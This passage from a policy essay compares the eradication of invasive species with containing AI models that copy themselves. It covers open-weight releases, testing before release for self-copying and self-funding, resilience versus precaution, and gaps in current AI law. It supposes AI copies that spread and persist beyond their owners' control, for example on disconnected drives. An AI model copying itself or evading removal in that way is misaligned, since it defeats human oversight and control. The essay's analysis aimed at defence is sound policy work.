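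Governments still tend to spend late on invasive species. For invasive rodents, management spending after arrival has been 50 times the spending before it, according to *Economic costs of invasive rodents worldwide*. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) estimates that delays in managing invasive species have added about $1.2 trillion to their cost.

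*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) examined 173 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 88 (51 percent) succeeded. The true rate may be a little higher, because the study counted campaigns that were still running as failures. Campaigns did better if they began within four years of detection and while the infestation was small. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites another analysis that puts the chance of success at about 50 percent for infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare and 25 percent for those of 100 to 1,000 hectares. According to the Victorian framework, weed infestations larger than 1,000 hectares can almost never be eradicated.

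The size of an infestation matters so much because eradication has to remove every individual that can reproduce. If a team has a 99 percent chance of clearing each site, it has about a 90 percent chance of clearing all of ten sites but less than a 1 percent chance of clearing all of 500. Any survivors then spread again. Seeds can also survive in the soil for years, long after voters stop supporting funding for the search.

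Early action is hard to justify to those voters because the damage may not have started. *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species* finds that for three invasive mammals in Japan, including the small Indian mongoose, costs stay minimal until the population passes a certain density and then rise steeply. In *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations*, Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues (2014) show that if eradication fails, switching to containment is often not worth the money. Control can still reduce the harm and let native plants recover.

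The figures for land and years don't apply to software. The population in the earlier example, which doubled every nine days, would grow from ten copies to 1,000 in two months, so a response within four years would be far too late. But a cloud company can search a million machines more easily than anyone can search a million hectares. Responders would still need to reach every site, and a copy of the weights on a disconnected drive is as hard to find as a seed in the soil.

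### Whether publishing weights is an irreversible release

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that the developer can't ensure every copy is deleted. If 10,000 people download the file and 99.9 percent delete it when the developer asks, ten people still have copies. Any of them can post it again at any time, because the file, unlike a seed, never gets too old to use.

But a weight file doesn't multiply without help. The Victorian framework treats a species that is present but has not escaped into the environment as a case for prevention, and counts removal as eradication only once the species can reproduce and spread unassisted. By that standard, open-weight models are like plants on sale in garden centres, because they are nearly everywhere but people still look after them.

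Victoria does not allow anyone to introduce a new species until officials have judged the risks acceptable. The equivalent for AI would be to test, before a developer publishes a model's weights, whether the model can copy itself and earn enough money to cover its running costs. Testers would first have to fine-tune away the model's refusals, since some users will do the same. Waiting hurts researchers and small companies, but the developer can still publish the weights later, and it can't take them back once it has published them.

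An old model may also become less dangerous as defences improve and newer models take the paid work it could have done. This is somewhat reassuring about models already published, unless people keep improving them.

How much a delay achieves depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. A delay of a few months could still be worthwhile if companies use it to fix the flaws that the new model can exploit.

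### Precaution or resilience

Müller and colleagues base their case for strict rules on the precautionary principle. But the version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "cost-effective measures", so it doesn't settle which rules qualify. Requiring approval before an agent rents servers is probably cost-effective, but a worldwide ban on open-weight models would need a much stronger argument.

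Kapoor and Narayanan think such bans would be too burdensome and achieve too little. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent that they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known. A government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict open weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They also point to the United States' attempt to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. Courts and officials eventually abandoned the attempt.

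In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one. People built resilience to internet worms by improving software, patching it faster and paying those who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

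Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, but resilience would also help against software that spreads by itself without a malicious user, because better-defended computers remove intruders sooner. In the earlier example, a slightly higher removal rate on careless hosts was enough to stop a population from growing. Strengthening these defenses makes sense even for people who are unsure which comparison is right, because they are useful whether AI turns out to be an invader or an ordinary technology.

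Resilience is much weaker against the worst case that worries Müller and colleagues, because a society can't adapt after it has collapsed. It also has to be in place before the harm occurs. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that underinvestment is structural, because a few organisations pay for preparations that benefit everyone. More money alone may not fix this. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", but ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered views from more than 50 experts, who couldn't entirely agree on what resilience means.

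The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. A government can also pay for hospitals' computer security while forbidding agents to copy themselves. The camps mainly disagree about restricting open weights, the precaution that has the greatest downsides for the public.

### What the law requires

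The law requires few of these measures. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves as a risk to consider, but the Act does not specifically forbid self-copying, require a person to approve it or make developers keep lineage records. Rana and Singh note that neither the Act nor the voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST would by itself reveal when an AI system had become a population that selection could act on.

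California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but it too has no rules on lineages. At the federal level, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. Existing laws against breaking into computers apply to people and companies, so a court would have nobody to punish for the actions of a copy without an owner.
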